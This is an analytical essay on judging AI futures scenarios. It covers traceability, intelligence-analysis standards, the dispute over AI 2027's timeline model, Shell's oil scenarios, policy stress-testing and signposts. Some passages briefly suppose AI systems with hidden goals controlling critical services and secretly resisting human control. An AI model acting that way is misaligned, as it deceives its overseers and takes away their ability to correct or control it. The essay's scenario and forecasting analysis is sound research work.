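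Using all three sets together would fill several of these gaps. But although the sets have different publishers, they are not fully independent. CFG thanks Hobbs and Docherty, two of the OECD paper's authors, for contributing to its scenarios, and its expert group included members of the AI Futures Project. Britain's AI Security Institute helped the Government Office for Science with its set, and Hobbs and colleagues interviewed one of the institute's researchers. If all three sets omit the same future, that is weak evidence that it can safely be ignored, because their writers had been talking to each other.

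### What a single story can add

A single-path narrative has almost no range, but it can help other people build sets with more. CFG credits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, with early hints about which factors to track, including the supply of computing power and competition between organisations. The author of a detailed story has to deal with these factors, whereas a workshop group filling in a grid can leave them vague. Kokotajlo later led the writing of AI 2027, whose second ending gives it a little range, as the paired endings do in CFG's set.

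A single scenario cannot show how a policy would work in a different world. A limit on how quickly AI companies may automate their own research could be vital in the world of AI 2027 but pointless if progress stalls. A reader who prepares only for the AI 2027 world might spend years and much political goodwill on the wrong problem.

In scenario discovery terms, a single path is one run out of the 10,000. If a plan fails in that run for believable reasons, that is enough to show that it needs another look. If it succeeds, the reader has learned very little about how the plan would do in the other 9,999.

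## Traceability and agreement between raters

Two readers can disagree about the same scenario because they want it for different purposes, or because the writer left gaps that they filled differently. Better documentation can prevent the second kind of disagreement. A scenario is traceable if an outsider can follow each element back to the assumption, source or judgment it came from.

People who helped write a scenario know which figures were guesses and what the group argued about. Everyone else needs a written account to decide whether and how to use the scenario, so Kosow treats traceability as a substitute for having taken part. She tested this idea in the Lima water project and in a German project that built scenarios for environmental models, using 32 interviews with people inside and outside the two teams. She rated how well readers could trace four things, from 1 (very low) to 6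 (very high).

| What a reader should be able to trace | Outsiders or people new to the method | Insiders who knew the method |
|---|---|---|
| Which future developments the writers considered | 5 | 5 |
| How the writers thought these influence one another | 2 | 6 |
| Why each scenario combines the developments it does | 3 | 6 |
| Why the set has these scenarios and not others | Hardly at all | 3 in the German project, 1 in Lima |

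Both teams used cross-impact balance analysis, so they had a written score for every influence. But once they had turned the scores into stories and model inputs, outsiders could no longer see the influences. An AI scenario written without such scores will probably be even harder to trace.

Every reason rests on further reasons, so no account of a scenario's reasoning can be complete. Kosow stops at the first level of assumptions, though she concedes that her first question mixes up what the writers assumed with why they assumed it. She also cites Jeroen van der Sluijs's finding that even published simulation models contain hundreds of unstated assumptions. A workable minimum is to state the assumptions, their sources, who made each judgment and which details the argument depends on. A long appendix may be little help if it leaves out which details matter to the argument.

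### The intelligence agencies' standard

American intelligence agencies have had written rules on much of this since 2007. Congress demanded them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the office renewed them in 2015 and 2023.

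ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) has five standards, and the fifth contains nine rules of "tradecraft". Several of these rules suit scenarios well. Analysts must describe their sources and methods, including the quality of each, and separate information from their own assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption (a "linchpin"), or an assumption fills a gap in the information, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also examine alternatives, including possible futures, and explain any change from their earlier judgments.

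The linchpin rule would have improved the Citrini memo. The crash it describes depends on AI staying cheaper than office workers, an assumption readers had to learn about from Citadel Securities.

Other parts of the directive fit scenarios badly. Analysts must state how likely events are, using fixed terms such as "likely" for 55 to 80%, and must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The Government Office for Science's scenarios would break that rule by design. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would break the ban on shaping analysis to promote a policy, because promoting a policy is its purpose.

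ODNI also has a scale for grading reports against the tradecraft rules, which describes in detail what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) noted that the document did not appear to be public, although the scale rewards showing one's work.

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people using the scale agree with each other. They hired 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, and trained them for two hours. Each rater then scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over four days. The team dropped the rule about explaining changes because there were no earlier reports to compare them with.

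The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, not from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging several raters' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

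k · r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured 0.61 and 0.90. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, and expect real problems to be harder to grade than their self-contained ones. A scenario about AI in 2030 should be even harder to grade. Better training might help. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), three of the same researchers argued that it can substantially improve agreement.

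Some raters thought the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". One report scored highly without answering the question. Raters also complained that a writer who gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one who explained it badly lost marks. This encourages writers to explain less. Raters applied the rule on charts and other visual material very inconsistently, and dropping it improved agreement among three raters almost as much as adding three more raters.

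High agreement doesn't prove that a scale measures quality, as Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge. For example, raters would agree perfectly if they graded reports by word count.

### The dispute over AI 2027's model

*AI 2027* came with research appendices and its simulation code, so outsiders could trace more of it than of most scenarios. One appendix estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025 a computational physicist who posts online as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which goes through the model behind this estimate line by line.

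The simpler of the appendix's two methods starts from the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The model's starting value is 15 minutes in early 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought AI would be a superhuman coder when it could do ten-year tasks. The other, Nikola Jurkovic, thought six-week tasks would be enough.

The forecasters gave about 40% probability to each of two growth curves. On the first, task length doubles every 4.5 months. On the second, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the time for the first doubling and α is the reduction, n doublings take

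T · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ approaches zero, so the total can never exceed T ÷ α = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. At 45 months, the formula gives tasks of infinite length. The table shows what the two curves imply, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the model's additional adjustment for AI speeding up its own development.

| Starting from 15-minute tasks | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
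|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week tasks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten-year tasks (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Tasks of any length | No limit | Never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve they are only eight months apart. The assumption that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last matters far more. If it were 5%, the ten-year threshold would take 51 months instead of 37. Yet titotal found that the forecasters had fixed the figure at exactly 10%, without giving a range of uncertainty or explaining the choice. The starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulated arrival dates still peaked in 2026.

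The forecasters did give arguments for acceleration in general. They suggested, for example, that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But this argument is compatible with many curves. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, the task length had reached infinity on one curve and a few months on the other.

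The critique also found that the code did not use the result of a curve the forecasters had fitted for their preferred method. They had fitted it to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. Each forecaster had instead entered a personal estimate of the date, and Jurkovic's was mostly earlier than the fitted curve implied. The accelerating graph that the team had been sharing online also did not come from the model.

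In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph did not represent the model well and apologised for it. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, promised to make clear which inputs were judgments, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, and argued that a flawed model was better than none. A longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, estimated that the main correction delayed the median date by about nine months.

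They are right that no forecast of this kind can avoid judgment, because the data are too few to choose between the curves. But each judgment should therefore be labeled clearly, and the original appendix made some of them look like results. The later forecasts do this better, because a reader can see what came from the model and what the forecaster added. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (January 2026), one forecaster's median for automated coding is about a year and a half later than the model's output. For more capable AI, the same forecaster's median is a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The team has kept revising the model, and reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

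Publishing the code made most of this criticism possible. Nobody could have learned from the story alone that the RE-Bench curve was unused or that the starting point barely mattered. The forecasters also published an "all things considered" forecast that adjusted for politics and the economy, but they did not explain how, so titotal left it out of the critique. A writer could therefore avoid embarrassment by publishing less. Counting known errors is a fair way to compare two scenarios only if both writers have shown about the same amount of work.

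Traceability also let readers correct the critic. At first, titotal called the RE-Bench passage a falsehood, partly in the belief that the write-up never listed the forecasters' own dates. A table in the write-up did list them. titotal apologised but maintained that the write-up gave the wrong impression.

Outsiders who examined the same code did not all notice the same things. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had already run the simulation and set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed several of the flaws that titotal found. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes expected too close a fit with past data. The forecasters and their critics eventually agreed on most of what the code did, but they still disagreed about how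 much the flaws mattered, which more documentation could not have settled.

### Scoring scenarios

Some researchers have tried to make judgments of scenarios more consistent by scoring them against a list of criteria. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) tested the cone of plausibility, a technique that intelligence analysts use. The analyst lists the forces driving a situation, assumes how each will develop, and builds a baseline scenario from those assumptions. Changing some of the assumptions produces alternative scenarios. The "cone" is the range of plausible futures, which widens with time.

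The researchers trained people in the technique, then asked them what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Participants wrote three scenarios each on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The researchers scored these for completeness, relevance to the context, plausibility, coherence and a criterion they call order effects, or transparency.

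The scenarios were significantly more likely to score highly on coherence than on any other criterion. A writer can make a story coherent without knowing much about Turkey, but needs that knowledge to make it complete and relevant, so coherence is a poor sign that the rest of a scenario is sound. Best cases, worst cases and baselines did not differ in quality, but the scenarios people wrote first were better on relevance and transparency than later ones, possibly because people put most of their effort into the first. If so, a reader of an AI scenario set could ask which story the team wrote last and check it most carefully.

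In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami (2025) applied nearly the same criteria to another method used in defence and security. They also examined whether quality was related to the number of driving forces a writer used and to the indicators the writer chose to monitor.

In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) profiled 213 scenarios that organisations had already published, mostly from the first half of 2020. They used 11 points taken mainly from Crawford's typology. Some concerned the process, such as who wrote the scenario, whether decision-makers took part and whether the writers later revisited it. Others concerned the content, such as how complex the story was and whether it included implications for action. Two raters who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses coded every scenario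 separately, then discussed their codes until they agreed. The final codes therefore don't show how often the raters first disagreed, which a reader needs to know before trusting a single rater.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Written at arm's length from the people affected | 77% of scenarios |
| Decision-makers took part | 25 of 213 scenarios |
| For a general audience, not a particular sector or organisation | 66% of scenarios |
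| Simple snapshots of one moment | 76% of scenarios |
| Revisited by their publishers | 5 organisations of about 40 |

The Economist Intelligence Unit published 48 of the 213 scenarios, almost a quarter, so its habits strongly affect any percentage of scenarios. Crawford and Wright also report that 16 publications, or 7.5% of the dataset, included implications for action. They seem to have divided 16 publications by 213 scenarios. As a share of the 43 publications, the figure would be 37%, which makes their complaint that writers neglected practical advice much weaker. Readers can check this because the paper gives the counts as well as the percentage.

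The larger problem is that Crawford and Wright decided in advance what good practice was. They cite earlier research in support, but they could not find out what effect the 213 scenarios had on anyone. A scenario written by consultants at a desk scores low on process even if it helped a hospital order enough ventilators, while a workshop full of local officials would score well even if the officials changed none of their plans.

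In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) drew criteria for crisis management scenarios from the research literature and added creativity, which such scales can easily leave out. Before using the method on a set of real scenarios, they had scholars and practitioners apply it and measured how far their ratings agreed. They were right to test agreement first, since scores that vary with the rater cannot measure anything else reliably. But people who work in the same field may agree because they learned the same ideas about good scenarios. A better test would include ministers or hospital managers, who have to act on the scenarios and may have different ideas about quality.

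These lists of criteria also differ. Steinmann (2024) contrasts the five criteria that Dhami and colleagues used with an earlier set consisting of credibility, transferability and legitimacy. Two teams of raters using different lists could each agree perfectly among themselves and still rank the same scenarios differently.

To learn whether high-scoring scenarios serve users better, researchers would have to give some planners high-scoring scenarios and others low-scoring ones, then compare their decisions. The scores may not predict much about how well scenarios serve users. Kosow found that traceability and consistency mattered little to the people she interviewed, including the modellers, and suspected that they were judging scenarios by other, more practical standards.

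## Usefulness for decisions

One practical standard is that a scenario is good if its users make better decisions than they would have made without it. By this standard, a story about 2030 can be wrong in nearly every detail and still be worth writing, as a fire drill is worth holding in a building that never has a fire.

It is hard to judge whether a scenario has led to a better decision. Suppose an oil company can build a refinery for $100 million. It will be worth $160 million if demand for oil keeps growing, and $40 million if the oil price jumps and demand stalls. On average, building pays only if the chance of a price jump is below 50%. A manager who puts the chance at 10% decides to build. Then she reads a vivid scenario about an oil crisis, raises her estimate to 60% and cancels the project.

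If the evidence at the time supported a 70% chance of a crisis, the scenario saved the company an expected $24 million. If the evidence supported only 20%, it cost the company an expected $36 million. The scenario and its effect on the manager are the same in both cases, so judging whether it was useful requires some view of how likely the crisis was. This is a problem for anyone who proposes usefulness as a way to avoid judging likelihood.

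### Shell before the oil shock

People usually cite Royal Dutch Shell's experience in the early 1970s as proof that scenarios improve decisions. Since 1965 the company had planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admits that his team's first attempt to replace it failed. In 1971 the planners showed top managers four scenarios: steady growth, a tripling of oil-producing countries' tax, a weak world economy, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers could not use them because they only quantified uncertainties the managers already knew about.

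Wack's team then looked for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences are still to come. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, floods will reach the cities downstream within days. The team found the equivalent for the oil market in the position of the exporting countries. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping them much faster. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink. Both had good reasons to pump less and charge more, while the United States, Europe and Japan needed more imported oil every year.

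In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when an agreement between the companies and the producing countries was due for renegotiation. The second described what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. One of its scenarios depended on three very unlikely conditions. Explorers would have to make large finds in every oil region at once, although Shell's experts gave each region only a 30% chance, which for three independent regions means a combined chance of less than 3%. The producing countries would have to willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers. And supplies would have to escape any interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss.

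The second family of scenarios was probably the cleverest part of the exercise, because it spelled out assumptions that managers who expected business as usual had never had to state. Top management decided to spread scenario planning through the company and to warn governments. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

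Wack concluded that scenarios should change how managers see the world, and that writing a good document was the wrong goal. Managers make decisions within a mental model, and a scenario that leaves the model unchanged is "like water on a stone". The 1973 version therefore treated the disruption as certain and left only its date and size open. The planners told production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners that their industry would become a low-growth one. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973.

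### What the insiders dispute

Shell (2013) credits its scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and other installations that it sold or decided not to replace. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows what the company would have done without the scenarios.

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, has gone back to the original documents. The first three figures below come from his *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022).

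| Estimate or outcome | Oil price per barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell study, January 1971 | No more than $2.75 by 1975 |
| Highest of Shell's scenarios, January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Jefferson's own guess to Shell's chairman, by his account | $10–12 |
| Official price of Saudi crude, January 1974 | $11.65 |

The scenarios therefore got the direction and cause of the shock right, but put it about two years too late and underestimated its size by almost half. These errors would not have mattered for many decisions, since a manager who expected the price to double had enough reason to cancel a refinery.

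The same planning work also contributed to an expensive mistake, which admirers of the scenarios seldom count against the gains. Jimmy Davidson, then Shell's head of planning, later recalled that the work led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a new type of reactor. By 1981 Shell had decided that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner, Gulf, bought out Shell's share.

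The management magazine strategy+business credits Wack's team with alerting Shell's directors to the oil price shock of 1979 and the price collapse of 1986, but Jefferson says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland missed the growing danger in the Middle East and prepared too late for the collapse. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Iranian opposition would overthrow the Shah, but only one other member of the scenario team agreed. Hard Times, a scenario Jefferson produced for Shell's European office in November 1979, did have the oil price rising and then falling. Jefferson also has a personal interest in who gets the credit and was not at Shell before the embargo, but the documents support the point about prices.

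The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios changed Shell's strategy at all, and regards the method more as a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, accepts that Wack and his promoters exaggerated, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work influenced the company.

The influence of Shell's scenarios did not last. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. Although both had worked for Shell, they report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the team came close to being shut down at least three times. It recovered after its new head, Kees van der Heijden, began interviewing executives about their concerns before writing anything. In 1989 the team also settled on two scenarios at a time,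 because managers given three tended to treat the middle one as the best guess. Readers given slow, medium and fast scenarios of AI progress are likely to do the same.

### Evidence from studies

One company's history cannot show whether scenarios generally improve decisions. A 2009 European Environment Agency review of 52 studies found little compelling evidence for the large claims made for scenarios. It found no study that had checked whether organisations that used scenarios to choose their strategies did better afterwards. Three of the four reviewers worked for RAND's European arm and the other, Robert Lempert, develops scenario methods at RAND, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

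Only one empirical study of company performance was found, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), covering British water suppliers and IT consultancies. Firms that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out in the Strategic Management Journal that the causation could run the other way, because a successful firm can better afford a planning department. Water companies are also an odd choice for testing the effect, since their profits depend heavily on the prices a regulator lets them charge.

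Experiments can show whether scenarios cause better decisions, but there are few of them. Phadnis and colleagues found only three that tested whether scenarios affect managerial judgment, all on students. Two measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), studied 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. For example, people may back a project described as having a 70% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30% chance of failure. Decision quality was rated only by the students themselves, and those who used scenarios gave higher ratings than those who used traditional planning tools.

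Studies of working managers mostly show that scenarios change what managers choose or how they decide, but not that these changes are improvements. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes workshops in which executives often changed their choices dramatically and leaned towards more flexible options, while their confidence stayed the same. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies shifted towards a more intuitive style of deciding, which might help a cautious engineer but harm a reckless one. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, another study without random assignment, participants' perceptions of their organisations' agility did not change significantly.

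Researchers can score decisions properly only if they know which choices were good, and they know this best in a game they designed. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players had to change their strategy to succeed. Players who worked through several scenarios were better at switching, partly because they came to believe in the new strategy. This supports Wack's theory quite directly. But because the game rewarded switching, it cannot show whether scenarios would also lead people to abandon a strategy they should keep.

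*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment most relevant to AI. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several conflicting goals and a very uncertain future. One group used software that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and the other used software that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad and how likely the worst cases are, since a robust strategy usually gives up some gain in the more likely futures.

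American intelligence analysts learn structured techniques that include writing alternative futures. A RAND report (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that intelligence agencies also had not systematically checked whether these techniques worked. In a small pilot study, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did. The pilot did not establish that the reports using the techniques were more accurate or that anyone made better decisions after reading them.

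Controlled studies since 2020 have not filled the gap. The 2025 experiment on British house prices, for instance, measured how wide a range people gave, but not how they would have used it.

Two of the European Environment Agency's findings are discouraging for published AI scenarios. Most of the benefits seem to come from taking part in building scenarios, but nearly everyone who encounters an AI scenario only reads it. Managers may also reject scenarios with threats they have no workable response to. For example, a local official who reads that AI systems will secretly resist human control by 2030 may well conclude that there is nothing a local official can do.

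### Testing a policy against every future

Governments mostly use AI scenario sets for stress-testing. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Government Office for Science tells departments to ask where a plan still works, where it fails, and which changes would help in several scenarios. It also tells them to separate the changes they can make now from those that require influencing someone else.

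One example is a British law that would make AI developers strictly liable for serious harm caused by their systems, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

| Future in 2030 | What happens under the law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Serious harm is rare, and developers can insure against it cheaply | Works, but changes little |
| Open Frontier | Criminals misuse models that anyone can download, and many of the developers are abroad or have little money | Mostly fails |
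| Augmented Growth | Developers follow shared safety standards, which also help courts and insurers to judge risks | Works |
| Transformation Economy | AI systems are generally safe, and the main harm is lost jobs, for which workers cannot sue | Misses the main problem |
| Take-Off | AI systems with hidden goals control critical services, and damages would come after the disaster | Fails |

The law's success in two of the five futures does not show how likely it is to work, because the futures are not equally likely. The reasons it fails in the others are more informative. The law works only if injured people can find a defendant who has money and is within reach of a British court, and if the harm is small enough to compensate. An official could therefore add a rule that anyone selling AI services in Britain must carry insurance. This would help somewhat in Open Frontier, where victims could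 claim against the seller if they could not find the model's developer. It would do nothing in Take-Off, which needs a different policy.

Because the five scenarios leave out new British policies, none of them shows how people would react to the law. Developers might keep their best systems out of Britain, and hospitals might then have to use worse ones. An official will miss this if she only compares the law with the scenarios as written, so she has to rewrite each scenario with the law in it.

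There is little public evidence of how departments have used the scenarios. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the 2023 set to test policies and that it is in regular demand. Its foreword and introduction give no example of a policy that changed as a result. The health department's adaptation of three of the newer scenarios is documented, but it shows only that officials took the set seriously enough to build on it.

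### Writing a story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project recommends a different exercise called scenario scrutiny, in which someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story where it makes the world better. Being unable to write one is a serious warning sign. Writing one shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard, which isn't enough to justify adopting it.

The group tested liability law this way, using the world of *AI 2027*. There, an American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it can't tell whether the system is safe. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the American company carries on, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it loses its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects either choice. The group accepts that liability could still help in a story about criminals misusing AI, so testing liability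 fairly means writing such a story.

Suppose Parliament passes the law in 2027. In 2028 a gang uses an American company's model to shut down several hospitals' computers, and patients die. Their families sue, and a court orders the company to pay £2 billion. Insurers then refuse to cover any developer that has not tested its models for hacking ability. Developers start testing, and a similar attack in 2029 fails because the newest models won't help with it.

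Each sentence raises a question that the one-line proposal did not. How do the families prove which model the gang used? How does a British court collect £2 billion from an American company? Why doesn't the company leave, when Britain is only about 3% of the world economy? And why did the insurers wait for a disaster? The author could answer these questions by having the law require developers to keep records of how people use their models and to hold insurance from the first day. She could also have it require any company selling in Britain to keep enough money there to pay claims. But that would give the company another reason to leave unless larger markets passed similar laws, which Parliament cannot arrange.

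The proposal is now much more specific, and it clearly depends on other countries. The exercise has not shown that the law is a good idea, partly because the author chose a story that suited it. For policies that solve only part of a problem, the AI Futures Project suggests asking how far the author had to depart from the most likely future to find one where the policy mattered. Here she needed a gang that used a traceable model from a rich company, whereas in Open Frontier the gang would have downloaded one for free.

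*AI 2040: Plan A* is the group's attempt to examine a whole strategy by writing it out as a scenario. It assumes that governments do what the writers recommend, so it can test whether the plan would work but not whether anyone would adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the story until the United States makes a deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because a deal would be easier once a version of it was already working at home. Writing the plan out in order made this mistake, if it is one, much easier to see, though it did not prevent it.

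### Useful to whom?

If changing what people do were enough to make a scenario good, a persuasive falsehood could be a good scenario. Shell's planners set out to persuade, and Newland described the job as "trying to manipulate people into being open-minded". Turnbull recounts how Wack and Newland decided to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, until tension reached breaking point and the planners could sway the executives' subconscious minds. That tactic would work just as well for a scenario with no evidence behind it.

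A scenario's usefulness to its writer can also differ from its usefulness to the reader. In autumn 1973 Shell's planners presented their crisis scenario to the governments of oil-importing countries and recommended saving energy, which was unexpected advice from an oil company. Turnbull argues that Shell hoped to weaken the producing countries' bargaining power and to discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) describes the scenarios more generally as "tools of influence" that presented multinational companies as the natural guardians of the world's oil. But the warning was largely correct, and a government that had acted on it early would have been better prepared. A writer's motive is a reason to check a scenario carefully, but it doesn't make the scenario false.

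The same caution applies to AI, where scenario writers include companies that sell the technology and groups that campaign to slow it down.

The objection rules out persuasion as a measure of quality. It is weaker against usefulness, if usefulness means better decisions given the evidence available at the time. In the refinery example, the scenario changed the manager's mind in both cases but helped her in only one. However, usefulness can't be the only criterion, because to tell whether a changed decision is better, a reader has to judge whether the scenario's causal reasoning is sound and roughly how likely the outcome is.

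When nobody can make that judgment with much confidence, Shell's phantom scenarios suggest a partial substitute, which is to ask how much harm a decision would do if the scenario turned out to be wrong. A hospital that starts keeping offline copies of its patient records after reading about AI-assisted cyberattacks loses little if no attack comes. But if it stops training radiologists because a story describes AI replacing them by 2030, and that doesn't happen, it could be short of radiologists for years.

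## Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which scenario is coming closer. For example, a hospital that can't tell whether AI will replace radiologists by 2030 doesn't have to decide today. It can keep training radiologists and write down what it would expect to see by the end of 2027 if AI were on course to replace them, such as a regulator licensing software to report on scans with no doctor involved.

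A scenario writer can name signposts without saying how likely the scenario is. She only has to say how likely each signpost would be if the scenario were coming true. For example, she might write, "If AI is going to replace radiologists by 2030, a regulator will almost certainly have licensed such software by the end of 2027." If 2027 ends without a licence, that counts against the scenario, even though she never predicted it would happen.

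### The CIA's method

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for intelligence analysts, recommends a technique called Alternative Futures Analysis when a question is too complex or uncertain for analysts to trust a single prediction. They first interview experts and officials to define the question, such as how stable a new democracy will be in five years. A group then brainstorms the forces that could affect the answer and agrees on the two that are most important and most uncertain, perhaps economic growth and the army's attitude to civilian rule.

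The group then uses the two-axis method to write stories about four future worlds, and finally lists indicators for each one. For the world with slow growth and a hostile army, the list might include soldiers' pay arriving late and generals criticising the president in public.

The manual treats monitoring such lists as a separate technique. Analysts review the lists regularly and judge which scenario is emerging by how many of its indicators have changed. They may also keep a second list for each scenario, of events that would show it is not emerging. The second list is a good idea, but counting is a poor way to use either one, because ten events that would have happened anyway would outweigh one that could happen in only one scenario.

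### What a signpost is worth

A good signpost must be observable, so that people who disagree about the scenario can agree on whether the event happened. It needs a date, because otherwise the scenario's author can always claim that the event is still coming. A source the author does not control should report whether it happened. For instance, an AI company that writes a scenario about its own products should not run the test that shows whether the scenario is coming true.

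A signpost also has to be more likely in one scenario than in another. The rule for updating is

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(event | A) ÷ P(event | B)

where P(event | A) is the chance of the event if scenario A is the one unfolding. An event with a 60% chance in A and a 20% chance in B triples A's odds relative to B. If a reader thought the two equally likely, A is now three times as likely as B. If the event fails to happen, the ratio is 40% to 80%, and A's odds halve.

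The last column of the table gives the share of the uncertainty between A and B that the answer removes on average, measured as Shannon entropy. It assumes that A and B start out equally likely.

| Chance in A | Chance in B | A's odds if it happens | A's odds if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | × 3 | × 0.5 | 12% |
| 70% | 70% | × 1 | × 1 | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | × 5 | × 0.96 | 1% |
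| 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 | 21% |

An event that is equally likely in both scenarios doesn't help predict which is coming. A rare event can be strong evidence if it happens, but it usually won't, and its absence is very weak evidence. The most informative event in the table is one that A nearly requires. If it doesn't happen, A's odds fall to a tenth, so writers who want to say what would count against a scenario should look for events like this.

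Citrini's crisis and Bloch's boom both start from rapid AI progress, so another impressive model is about as likely in one as in the other and is not a sign that the crisis is coming. Consumer spending is a better signpost because it collapses in the crisis and holds up in the boom.

Likelihood ratios from several signposts can be multiplied only if the events are independent within each scenario. Three independent events, each with a 60% chance in scenario A and a 20% chance in scenario B, would raise A's odds relative to B 27-fold. But if firms hire fewer graduates, graduate unemployment rises, and fewer students apply to study accountancy, these are mostly the same evidence, and multiplying their ratios would overstate A's odds.

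The odds also compare only the scenarios on the list. An event can favour A over B when both are badly wrong.

### Question clusters

Some signposts appear too late to be useful. To address this, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) suggested in *A Better Crystal Ball* that skilled forecasters estimate the chance of each signpost before its date. If the estimates for most of a scenario's signposts start to rise, policymakers can react before any of the events happens.

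Tetlock's own research had found that scenario exercises can make experts' judgment worse, but he and Scoblic still saw a use for scenarios. They thought that scenarios give too broad a view to act on and forecasts too narrow a one. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on political events three to five years away. Tetlock and Scoblic therefore proposed breaking each long-range scenario into a cluster of short-term questions. Each question should pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could really see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

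They took their example from RAND, which had written four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Questions pointing towards the triumphant scenario included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. The questions were precise, but neither answer was very informative. Growth above 10% would have been very surprising in any of the scenarios, so it resembles the rare event in the table.

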